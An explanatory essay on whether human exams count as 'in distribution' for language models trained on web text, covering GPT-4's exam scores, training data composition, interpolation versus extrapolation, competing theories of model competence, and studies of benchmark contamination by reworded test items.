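# Are human exams simply in distribution for models trained on web text?

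## What does it mean for an exam to be in a model's training distribution?

A large language model is a computer program that, given some text, produces words likely to follow. Its abilities come from training on enormous quantities of writing, most of it from the web. Since 2023 such models have passed exams in law, medicine and many school subjects. These exams were written to assess human candidates, and researchers disagree about what the passes mean. Much of the disagreement is about whether the exams were *in distribution*, that is, similar enough to a model's training material that the model could pass without going far beyond the examples it was trained on.

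The best-known results come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. It lists the model's scores on more than thirty exams and coding tests next to those of the earlier GPT-3.5. OpenAI did no training specifically for these exams, and it paid contractors to grade the essays. Percentiles compare the model with human test-takers.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
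|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 213/400, about 10th percentile | 298/400, about 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, about 40th | 163, about 88th |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 43/150, 31st–33rd | 87/150, 99th–100th |
| SAT Math (college admission) | 590/800, about 70th | 700/800, about 89th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high school) | 1 of 5, 0–7th | 4 of 5, 43rd–59th |
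| AP English Literature | 2 of 5, 8th–22nd | 2 of 5, 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36/150, 10th–19th | 30/150, 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 260, below 5th | rating 392, below 5th |

Most of the scores rose together, in subjects with little in common. There were exceptions: GPT-4 did not improve on English literature, its AMC 10 score fell, and it solved no problems in roughly half of OpenAI's simulated Codeforces contests. Later models overcame these weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, records gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, few exams written for people still separate the strongest models from human experts.

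There are two competing explanations for why models have come to pass many human tests together. One, the deflationary argument, is that the tests are text and the web holds a lot of similar material. The other, the general-competence view, is that models have gained abilities that carry over to tasks unlike their training examples.

The choice matters for forecasting. GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of bar candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth. If the form of the test explains that jump, the jump is weak evidence of how fast AI will go from human novice to human expert in skills that nobody writes down. Examiners take many of these skills for granted. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat the example of a biology test, which doesn't need to include a question on whether animals are born, live for a while and die, because every student knows it. An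 examiner can infer such basic knowledge from a human candidate's score, but needs separate evidence to infer it from a model's.

### How developers build a language model

In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model reads a huge body of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its predictions. If the model learns rules of law or chemistry, it does so because they help it predict text, not because anyone wrote them in.

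Most companies keep the contents of that text secret, and OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it assembled GPT-4's. A useful exception is Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose builders published everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% computer code, and small amounts of mathematics and encyclopedia articles. This is hardly the web as it stands. The team began with about 253 billion crawled documents and kept fewer than one in twenty after removing spam, non-English pages and duplicates. It then raised the share of pages about science, mathematics and software well above their natural frequency, because small trial models did better on test questions that way. So even before anyone adds exam material on purpose, the training distribution leans toward the subjects that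 exams cover. (Developers do also add it on purpose: a shorter phase of Olmo 3's training included Reddit threads rewritten as multiple-choice questions.)

In *post-training*, which follows pretraining, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, people's preferences between answers, or graded tasks. Training on graded tasks usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Post-training hardly affected GPT-4's exam results in 2023. In OpenAI's tests, the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections before post-training and 74.0% after, so the ability came from pretraining.

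That has since changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come more from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The report gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube, while a reasoning model compared several candidates and chose the coffee bean as the better fit. For reasoning models, post-training material is as much a part of the training distribution as web text.

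A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with people. One of the most common, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams, it first showed the model several solved questions with explanations, then had it explain its own reasoning and took the letter it reached as its answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution on which a language model is evaluated. That seems right, because a model can be familiar with the content of an answer but not with the form that earns the mark.

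### The ladder of similarity

In classical machine learning, the term "in distribution" has a fairly clear meaning. A researcher takes one dataset of handwritten digits, trains on a random selection of most of it and tests on the rest. Bar exams and web pages were never part of a single dataset split this way, so here the term has to mean that the exam resembles the training text, which it can do to a greater or lesser degree.

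MMLU's astronomy section asks why the sky is blue. The options are that air molecules are bluish, that the sky reflects the oceans, that the atmosphere preferentially scatters short wavelengths (the correct answer), and that it absorbs all other colors. Whether this question counts as in distribution depends on how closely the training data must match it.

| Closest match | What the training data holds | What a correct answer shows |
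|---|---|---|
| The same item verbatim | The question, its four options and the answer key | Perhaps only recall |
| The same problem reworded | A forum thread on what gives a clear sky its color, or the item in Welsh | Recognition of the same content in other words |
| The same question type | Other four-option items that set one mechanism against popular mistakes, such as why the Moon has phases | Command of the format; the physics must come from elsewhere |
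| The same subject | Lecture notes on how air scatters light, with no exam question in them | Use of an explanation to answer a question it never posed |
| Anything expressible in text | English sentences on any topic | Most of what a student would have to do |

If "in distribution" means that exam questions appear word for word in the training data, then "exams are in distribution" is a strong claim. Anyone with access to the corpus can check it by searching, and it implies that scores should collapse on questions written after the data was collected. The claim is still strong if it covers reworded problems, though these are harder to search for.

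Most of the dispute belongs in the middle of the ladder, where a model has seen past questions of the same type and texts on the same subject. The questions supply the form of an answer and the texts supply the content, so the model can answer many new questions without anything we would call insight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made roughly this case soon after GPT-4's release in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). They describe memorization as a spectrum and argue that a model that has never seen a given question has still seen similar ones, so it can get by with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. They add that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work.

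Still, a student who prepares with a textbook and past papers also faces questions that resemble what they studied, and people don't usually dismiss the grade as an artifact. The difference is that models have read far more than any person could, so a degree of resemblance that would be remarkable luck for a student is routine for a model. Calling an exam "in distribution" doesn't settle how much to discount the model's score for this.

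In the weakest sense, an exam is in distribution if it can be written as text. That is true of a legal brief, and also of the proof of a conjecture that nobody has proved. Because it is true of every written test, it can't be used to predict how a model will score on any of them. Programming contests and school mathematics contests consist of text, and the web is full of both, yet GPT-4 scored near the bottom on them in 2023. GPT-3.5 was also trained on web text, and it failed where GPT-4 passed. Being made of text may be necessary for a language model to do well on an exam, but it isn't sufficient.

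### Why nobody agrees on a distance

To tell to what degree an exam is in distribution, we need to measure how far its questions are from the training corpus. The oldest method looks for shared strings. OpenAI stripped spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data. This method is fast, but it flags some questions it shouldn't and misses others it should flag. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it misses a question whose names and numbers have changed.

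*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a set of grade-school word problems. In the original, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day and she eats three. In the reworded version, they produce 16 eggs each day and she "consumes" three, and string matching finds no overlap. Rewordings like this can still raise scores. When the team trained a mid-sized model repeatedly on reworded MMLU questions, its accuracy on the originals rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. The team also found that string matching can match different problems, such as two MMLU questions about group theory that list the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

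The alternative is *embedding similarity*. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the researcher measures the angle between them. This catches paraphrases, but the researcher has to choose a cutoff. One that is too strict misses reworded items, while Yang and colleagues found that one that is too loose makes it hard to tell a reworded question about American history from any other question on the subject. They instead retrieved the nearest training items and had GPT-4 judge whether each posed the same problem. This works better, and *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that later searches of the same kind found reworded test items in real training data. But checking whether two items pose the same problem only helps with the top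 two rungs of the ladder. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that there is no objective answer to how similar is too similar.

Many researchers assume that their test data differ from the training data without measuring the difference. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, found that a growing share of studies that claim to test generalization do this, and attributed it to training corpora that are too large, and often too secret, to inspect. Nobody can say that anything in a bar exam is new to a model trained on web text, so a clean test requires a small, controlled training set. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written children's stories that contain essentially no spelling mistakes, so a typo is new to the model.

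Geometry seems to offer a solution, because it has an exact definition of going beyond the data. If every training example is a point, the *convex hull* is the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. It is a segment when the points lie on a line and a polygon when they lie in a plane. Predicting at a new point is interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

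*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that when each example has many measurements, a new example nearly always falls outside the hull of the existing ones. If height is the only measurement, a new person nearly always falls between the shortest and the tallest already on file. With a hundred measurements, nearly everyone is the most extreme case in some combination of them, which is enough to put them outside the hull. The paper cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. As a rough guide, that is 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions and a 28-digit number at 200. By comparison, Olmo 3's entire pretraining mix holds about 3.9 billion documents.

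Real data gave the same result. The team took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and examined its internal representation of new photographs. Using ten dimensions of that representation, 90% of the new photographs fell inside the hull of the training images. Using thirty, only 1% did, and the full representation has 512. Language models also represent their inputs in a great many dimensions, so there is little reason to expect text to be different. By this standard, a verbatim copy of the sky question is inside the hull, and practically everything else on the ladder, including the light paraphrase, is extrapolation. The team concluded that whether an input is inside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will do on it. So this definition doesn't support the claim that "models only interpolate", and it gives no reason to be impressed when they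 extrapolate.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull had been computed in the wrong space. A network's last layer may have 128 units whose activity varies in only a few independent ways. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed that layer in small image classifiers and found that four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve their accuracy, and that most test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space. Better networks needed fewer dimensions. Closeness to training examples also predicted correct answers better than hull membership did. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a network can learn to unfold the tangled surface on which its data lie, after which simple interpolation works well.

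Nobody has shown that reply to be right for a large language model taking an exam. If it is right, distance depends on the network as well as on the text. A model that represents the sky question close to lecture notes on scattered light has brought the question near its training data. But a physics teacher would count learning that connection as a large part of understanding the topic. Closeness in the model's own representations is therefore partly a product of the competence in dispute, so it can't be used to explain that competence away.

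## What do the two sides claim, and what does each predict?

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much an exam differs from a model's training text, so the two explanations have to be judged by their predictions. Neither explanation has an official version, and few of the researchers who contributed to either would accept all of its premises.

### The deflationary argument

1. Exams consist of text, and the training corpus holds a great deal of similar text, including past questions.
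2. Training on next-word prediction makes a model most accurate where the text it has to produce is common.
3. With enough similar examples, a model can reach correct answers by much shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs.
4. Examiners infer wider ability from a score by relying on facts about people that don't hold for models.
5. So when scores rise together on many exams, this mostly reflects what the corpus covers, and it is weak evidence about tasks the corpus doesn't cover.

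Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the claim about shallow reasoning, accept that it is sometimes enough at work too. They worry about cases with little precedent, such as the legal consequences of a new technology or a recent court decision. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they also complain that professional exams, especially the bar exam, give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standardized way. Language models are best at subject knowledge, so an exam overstates a model's usefulness more than a lawyer's.

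*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea that common text is easier for a model. Based on how language models are trained, it predicts that they will do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. The probability of the input should also matter, but less. The paper predicts these effects even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability has no bearing on which answer is correct.

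One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of thirteen to hide spoilers. A shift of two is no harder, but it is about sixty times rarer online, and GPT-4 decoded it much less accurately. Even with the common cipher, GPT-4 got 51% of messages right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

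P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the cipher text, and the second measures how likely that sentence is in general. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second doesn't affect the result. A model that is unsure of the cipher still has several candidates and tends to choose the more likely sentence. For example, with a rare shift of twelve, GPT-4 decoded the cipher text for "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

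McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model with further training in reasoning, and found that much of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though it used far more tokens on the second version. In the cipher test, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

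Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, goes further in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), describing what models do as *approximate retrieval*. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what it has stored, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of many texts, so an answer can be new as a string of words and still involve no reasoning. To test this, Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 problems about stacking blocks, and it produced correct plans for about 30% of them. When the group disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic the same, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, although conventional planning software can still solve the disguised problems.

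That is a fair test of whether a model depends on familiar wording. But Kambhampati also argues that when developers improve a model's planning by training it on planning problems, they have only turned planning into retrieval. If every success after training counts as retrieval, no result can count against the claim. People also practice skills until they no longer have to think about them, and we don't usually conclude that they have lost those skills.

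### What a score means for a person

Narayanan and Kapoor credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans lack *construct validity* when bots take them, meaning that they don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, gives an example from a test of common sense. A tree crashes through the roof of a house, the owner has to get "it" repaired, and the model must decide whether "it" means the tree or the roof. A model can choose the roof just because people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees. When researchers altered such sentences until they made no sense, the model RoBERTa still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

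Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) that examiners assume a person can't memorize vast collections of text related to the questions, and that a person who answers correctly can apply the same understanding to new situations. Mitchell made the same objection in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), adding that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, whereas a model's abilities are much more uneven.

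The fullest theory behind this objection is older than the exam results. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing to those tasks. Of two systems that start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Skill alone proves little, because developers can buy it with training data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation in a video game to the nearest one on file. Given unlimited examples, it can play any video game well, yet its ability to generalize never improves. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, since nobody is born knowing chess, so we can presume that this person could learn other things.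 We can't presume this of a chess program. (Chollet built the ARC visual puzzles to measure intelligence in this sense.)

Chollet also proposed a formula for how far a test goes beyond the training examples, its *generalization difficulty*:

GD = H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and the test solution is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. H is the length of the shortest program that can produce a given solution, and the vertical bar means that this program is given the training solution as input. The difficulty ranges from 0, when the training solution already passes the test, to 1, when it doesn't help.

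If a program has to learn addition from only three sums, the shortest one that gets them all right may just list the three answers, which is useless for a fourth sum. With a million varied sums, the shortest program is the rule for adding, so new sums have a difficulty of about zero. A huge corpus can therefore make an exam trivial in Chollet's sense if it has enough varied examples to determine the rule. One side will say that the exam required no generalization, and the other that a model which found the rule has learned to add. The formula clarifies this disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because nobody can compute H for a bar exam.

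### The general-competence view

1. Much of the web's text is the product of some procedure: somebody did a sum, fixed a program or applied a rule to a set of facts.
2. There are far too many such texts for a model to store them case by case, so learning the procedures reduces its prediction errors further.
3. Training to reduce those errors therefore teaches a model procedures as well as facts.
4. Procedures work on inputs that never appeared in training, and different subjects share many of them.
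5. So scores in unrelated subjects rise together because better procedures help with all of them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a prominent defender of this view. In a 2023 interview quoted in The Yale Review, he said that a network learning to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world, including people's hopes and motivations.

In March 2023, a team at Microsoft announced that it had found "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in GPT-4. Its tests included improvised tasks. In one, described in *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023), GPT-4 had to say how to stack nine eggs, a laptop, a nail, a bottle and a book in a stable pile. It suggested laying the laptop flat on the eggs to support the next layer. When Mitchell then tried a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow, GPT-4 suggested balancing the full glass on top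 of the marshmallow. Single examples like these prove little for either side. The Microsoft paper also had a section on planning failures that result from predicting only the next word.

Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a more systematic attempt. Webb's team converted the kind of shape puzzle found in IQ tests into sequences of numbers, and created the items from scratch so that no model could have seen them. GPT-3 outscored a group of undergraduates on some of the team's analogy tests. Mitchell praised the study but objected that turning pictures into numbers removes the visual part of the problem.

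More recent work supports individual premises. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimizing next-word error is enough to make a model produce text indistinguishable from the training distribution. If some test could tell the model's passages from real ones, that test could also be used to improve the model's predictions, so the error wouldn't yet be minimal. For example, if the solved equations in the corpus are usually right and the model's are often wrong, a program that checks equations can tell them apart, and the model can lower its error by getting better at algebra. This helps explain how predicting one word at a time can produce long, coherent arguments. But the guarantee covers only text like the training text, and the two sides disagree about questions unlike anything in the corpus.

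*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that something carries over. It found that training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics improved the later training in several domains. The benefit can't have come from learning facts about law or chemistry, because the abstract data contained none.

### Tracing answers back to documents

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether models learn procedures from web text. The researchers studied which training documents affect a model's answers, using two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents containing about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical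 ones. The mathematics was simple: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and equations to solve for *x*.

Ideally, the team would have removed one document, retrained the model and seen what changed. Nobody can afford to do that 5 million times, so it used an estimate called an *influence function*:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L describes how small changes in the weights alter the model's error on the document, and ∇f describes how the same changes alter the probability of the model's answer. H (unrelated to Chollet's H) describes the curvature of the overall training error around the model's current weights, which determines how far one document can shift them. A high score means the document made the answer more probable.

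The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even though the sample contained results of intermediate steps for many of the arithmetic questions. The influential documents tended instead to show how to do the calculation. For slope questions, code or a formula for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern.

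This is good evidence against the simplest version of retrieval, in which a model finds a stored answer. It is weaker evidence for general competence, because the shared influence was mostly limited to one type of task. Documents that helped with slopes generally did not have a similar influence on arithmetic or equations. Someone who holds the deflationary argument can accept all of this and say that the models can do slopes because the web teaches them.

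Ruis and colleagues also consider the opposite reading of their data, in which the documents that matter most for reasoning may be so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them. They think this is unlikely for such elementary mathematics, and it wouldn't explain why the documents they did find were so relevant. They don't deny that models sometimes retrieve answers from contaminated data.

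### Don't people study past papers too?

Kambhampati concedes that when people have practiced on old questions, it is also hard to tell whether they are remembering or reasoning. Interviewers may once have learned something about a candidate's analytical skills by asking why manhole covers are round. Now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. But Kambhampati argues that people prepare only as much as their time and inclination allow, a limit that doesn't apply to models.

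Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would get through about 2.2 billion words. Reading Olmo 3's pretraining text would take roughly two thousand such lifetimes. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, so by his definition the model's need for so much more experience to reach the same skill counts heavily against it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

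How much the amount of training text matters depends on what we want to know. A client who needs a contract checked has no reason to care how many contracts the model was trained on, provided it checks this one properly. But the amount matters a great deal for forecasting how soon models will master a skill that little has been written about. Sutskever, despite his confidence in next-word prediction, said in late 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people."

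### What would count against each side?

The two views partly overlap, since a model can learn real procedures and still apply them best to familiar material. The two sides disagree about how well those procedures work on unfamiliar material. The more plausible version of the deflationary argument predicts that a model will pass even a newly written bar exam if the questions are of a familiar type, and struggle otherwise.

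Both sides can also explain away almost any single result. A defender of the deflationary argument can call a task in distribution once a model has solved it, and a defender of general competence can blame a failure on a bad prompt. It is better for each side to say in advance which results would count against its view.

The strongest evidence against the deflationary argument would be models solving many problems that had no published solution, especially if the solutions needed new ideas. A few successes with lightly adapted old methods would weaken it only slightly. The general-competence view would be hardest to defend if scores fell sharply on new questions no harder than the old ones, or if exam scores rose for years with no improvement in the corresponding work. A drop of a few points wouldn't refute it, since people also do better on questions they have practiced.

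| Test | Deflationary argument predicts | General-competence view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | Scores fall, most of all when a small change makes the familiar answer wrong | Scores barely move if the new version is equally hard |
| New exams | Scores hold up on familiar question types and fall on unfamiliar ones | Scores hold up on unfamiliar types too |
| Scarce subjects | Scores follow the amount of training text on the subject, and a manual in the prompt helps little | A model can learn much of the subject from a manual, as a student would |
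| Unsolved problems | Successes are rare and stay close to published methods | Successes become common as models improve, and some need new ideas |
| Skills outside text | They lag far behind and don't improve when exam scores do | They improve along with exam scores, perhaps after a delay |
| Real work | Exam scores are a poor guide to performance | Models with better exam scores also do better work in the same field |

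## How much exam material is in the training data, and how much does it raise scores?

The deflationary argument assumes that the training data contains a lot of text like the exams. When training data includes test items or close equivalents, this is called *contamination*. OpenAI checked for contamination when it tested GPT-4 on exams, and flagged 39% of the LSAT questions. GPT-4's LSAT score was higher without those questions. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's exam results overall.

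That conclusion depends on how accurately the contaminated questions were flagged. If the training data also contained reworded copies of the "clean" questions, OpenAI was comparing one contaminated set with another.

### What the usual filters catch

OpenAI's 50-character check easily misses reworded questions. Fifty letters is roughly ten English words, so changing about one word in eight is usually enough to avoid a match. The check also didn't cover the answers, and OpenAI didn't run it on the post-training data, which it thought was too small to contain any particular question.

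Later checks are more thorough but still look for matching strings. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) examines 24 benchmarks. It tests a 50-character stretch starting at every word of an item, rather than three random ones as OpenAI did, and calls the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the stretches occur in the corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every method the developers named compares strings. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a check on meaning, and it gives no details.

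Benchmark designers can also put a *canary string*, a unique marker, in their test files. As *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* explains, a model that can reproduce the marker has probably trained on the file. But a forum post that discusses a question from the file won't contain the marker.

Outsiders who can't see the training data can test the model instead, for example by measuring whether it predicts the test items suspiciously well. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that additional reinforcement learning hides the evidence these detectors rely on. Developers of reasoning models use a lot of reinforcement learning, so when a detector finds no contamination, that is only weak evidence that the test items weren't in the training data.

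### Searching Olmo 3 for reworded items

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the open training data of Olmo 3 by meaning. They used four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming contest problems), the murder mysteries from a reasoning test called MuSR, and ZebraLogic (grid puzzles in which clues determine who owns what). The search had three steps:

1. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and computed an embedding for each passage.
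2. For each benchmark item, they ranked the passages by how close their embeddings were to the item's.
3. For MBPP and CodeForces, they took 100 close matches per item from each of five training datasets. A language model judged whether each was a *semantic duplicate*, meaning that learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs it had flagged.

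The paper's main example is an MBPP task about flattening a nested list, for example turning [1, [2, [3, 4]]] into [1, 2, 3, 4].

| | MBPP task | Training item |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure" | Notes in the code say that the input is a list that may contain other lists and the output is one flat list |
| Solution | Keeps a stack of unfinished lists, takes elements off the end, then reverses the result | Goes through the list from the front and calls itself on every inner list |

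A student who had worked through either the MBPP problem or the training item would find the other easy, but OpenAI's check would not match the two. Without spaces, the MBPP statement is 48 characters long, and the longest run it shares with the training item is about a dozen characters, around the words "nested list".

Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The team then ran published filters on the pairs it had found. GPT-4's 50-character check removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. These figures slightly understate how well the filters work, because Olmo 3's builders had already filtered their data, presumably removing some of the easy cases.

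The 76% figure for CodeForces depends on how many possible matches are checked, and it falls to 28% when only the closest one counts. The team calls its figures lower bounds, since it searched only a sample and its judge missed some real duplicates. But false matches could also inflate the figures, because one match among hundreds of candidates is enough to count a problem as contaminated. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, 63% of problems would have at least one false match among 100 candidates. The recheck should have removed many of these. The concern is minor for MBPP, because about 40% of the sampled candidates were marked as duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could produce.

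The definition of a duplicate is also broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two items state different problems that the same algorithm solves. For example, one MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string, and the item counted as its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The two problems are the same if you count each zero as +1 and each one as −1, but a programming teacher would give a student credit for noticing that. Such pairs belong in the disputed middle of the ladder of similarity, well below the reworded questions.

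A duplicate may also contain a wrong solution. For a task about the volume of a sphere, the search found a C function that computes 4/3 by integer division. The result is 1, so the function returns the wrong volume.

Of the other two benchmarks, the researchers found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries. For ZebraLogic, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in the stage before reinforcement learning, where the researchers found no duplicates, and then to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Training on exact copies of about half the test therefore came with a gain of less than five points, although a larger model might have memorized more.

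### What duplicates do to a score

To measure the effect, the team split each of three benchmarks in half and *finetuned* Olmo 3 (briefly trained it further) on duplicates of one half. It then tested the model on both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. The team uses the term *shallow generalization* for cases where scores rise on the half left out of finetuning but not on the control.

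For MuSR, the researchers had GPT-4 write new stories from the logic behind each mystery, such as which suspect had the means, motive and opportunity. In the most heavily altered versions, they also changed all the facts about the innocent suspect. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items. The table shows accuracy in percent, first on the half used for training and then on the untouched half.

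| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates | Similar text, not duplicates | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 65.3 to 68.6 | True Detective: 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 22.9 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

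(The MuSR duplicates here are the most heavily altered ones, and the ZebraLogic duplicates are simple paraphrases.)

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 22 points whether or not the model had practiced on a version of the mystery being tested. So the model had learned something about this kind of mystery and hadn't just memorized the culprits' names. Part of the gain came from the quality of the worked solutions, since accuracy reached only about 82% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost nine points.

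The evidence that these gains don't transfer is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with grid puzzles. HumanEval, which like MBPP is a set of Python exercises, was the only control that was both closely related and not too hard for the model. Accuracy on it rose by almost 12 points, more than on MBPP itself.

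Training on text that was similar to the test items but didn't duplicate them didn't raise scores on any benchmark. The team takes this to mean that sharing a topic isn't enough to raise scores, which would count against the looser versions of the deflationary argument. But for MuSR, the closest passages weren't very similar to the test items, and none resembled a murder mystery. The similar texts also came from Olmo 3's own training data, so the model may already have learned from them.

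#### A more realistic dose

Real training data doesn't consist entirely of duplicates, so the team also estimated a natural rate. Of the 0.1% of passages closest to an MBPP task, about 40% were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 passages overall. The team then built a set of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 mysteries. It trained three models on the clean set and on the contaminated one, with ten passes through the data. A third version of the set contained exact copies. This table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries.

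| Model | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates therefore added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that the models hadn't been trained on. For Olmo 3, the advantage appeared only late in training, and part of it came from a drop in the clean model's score, from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

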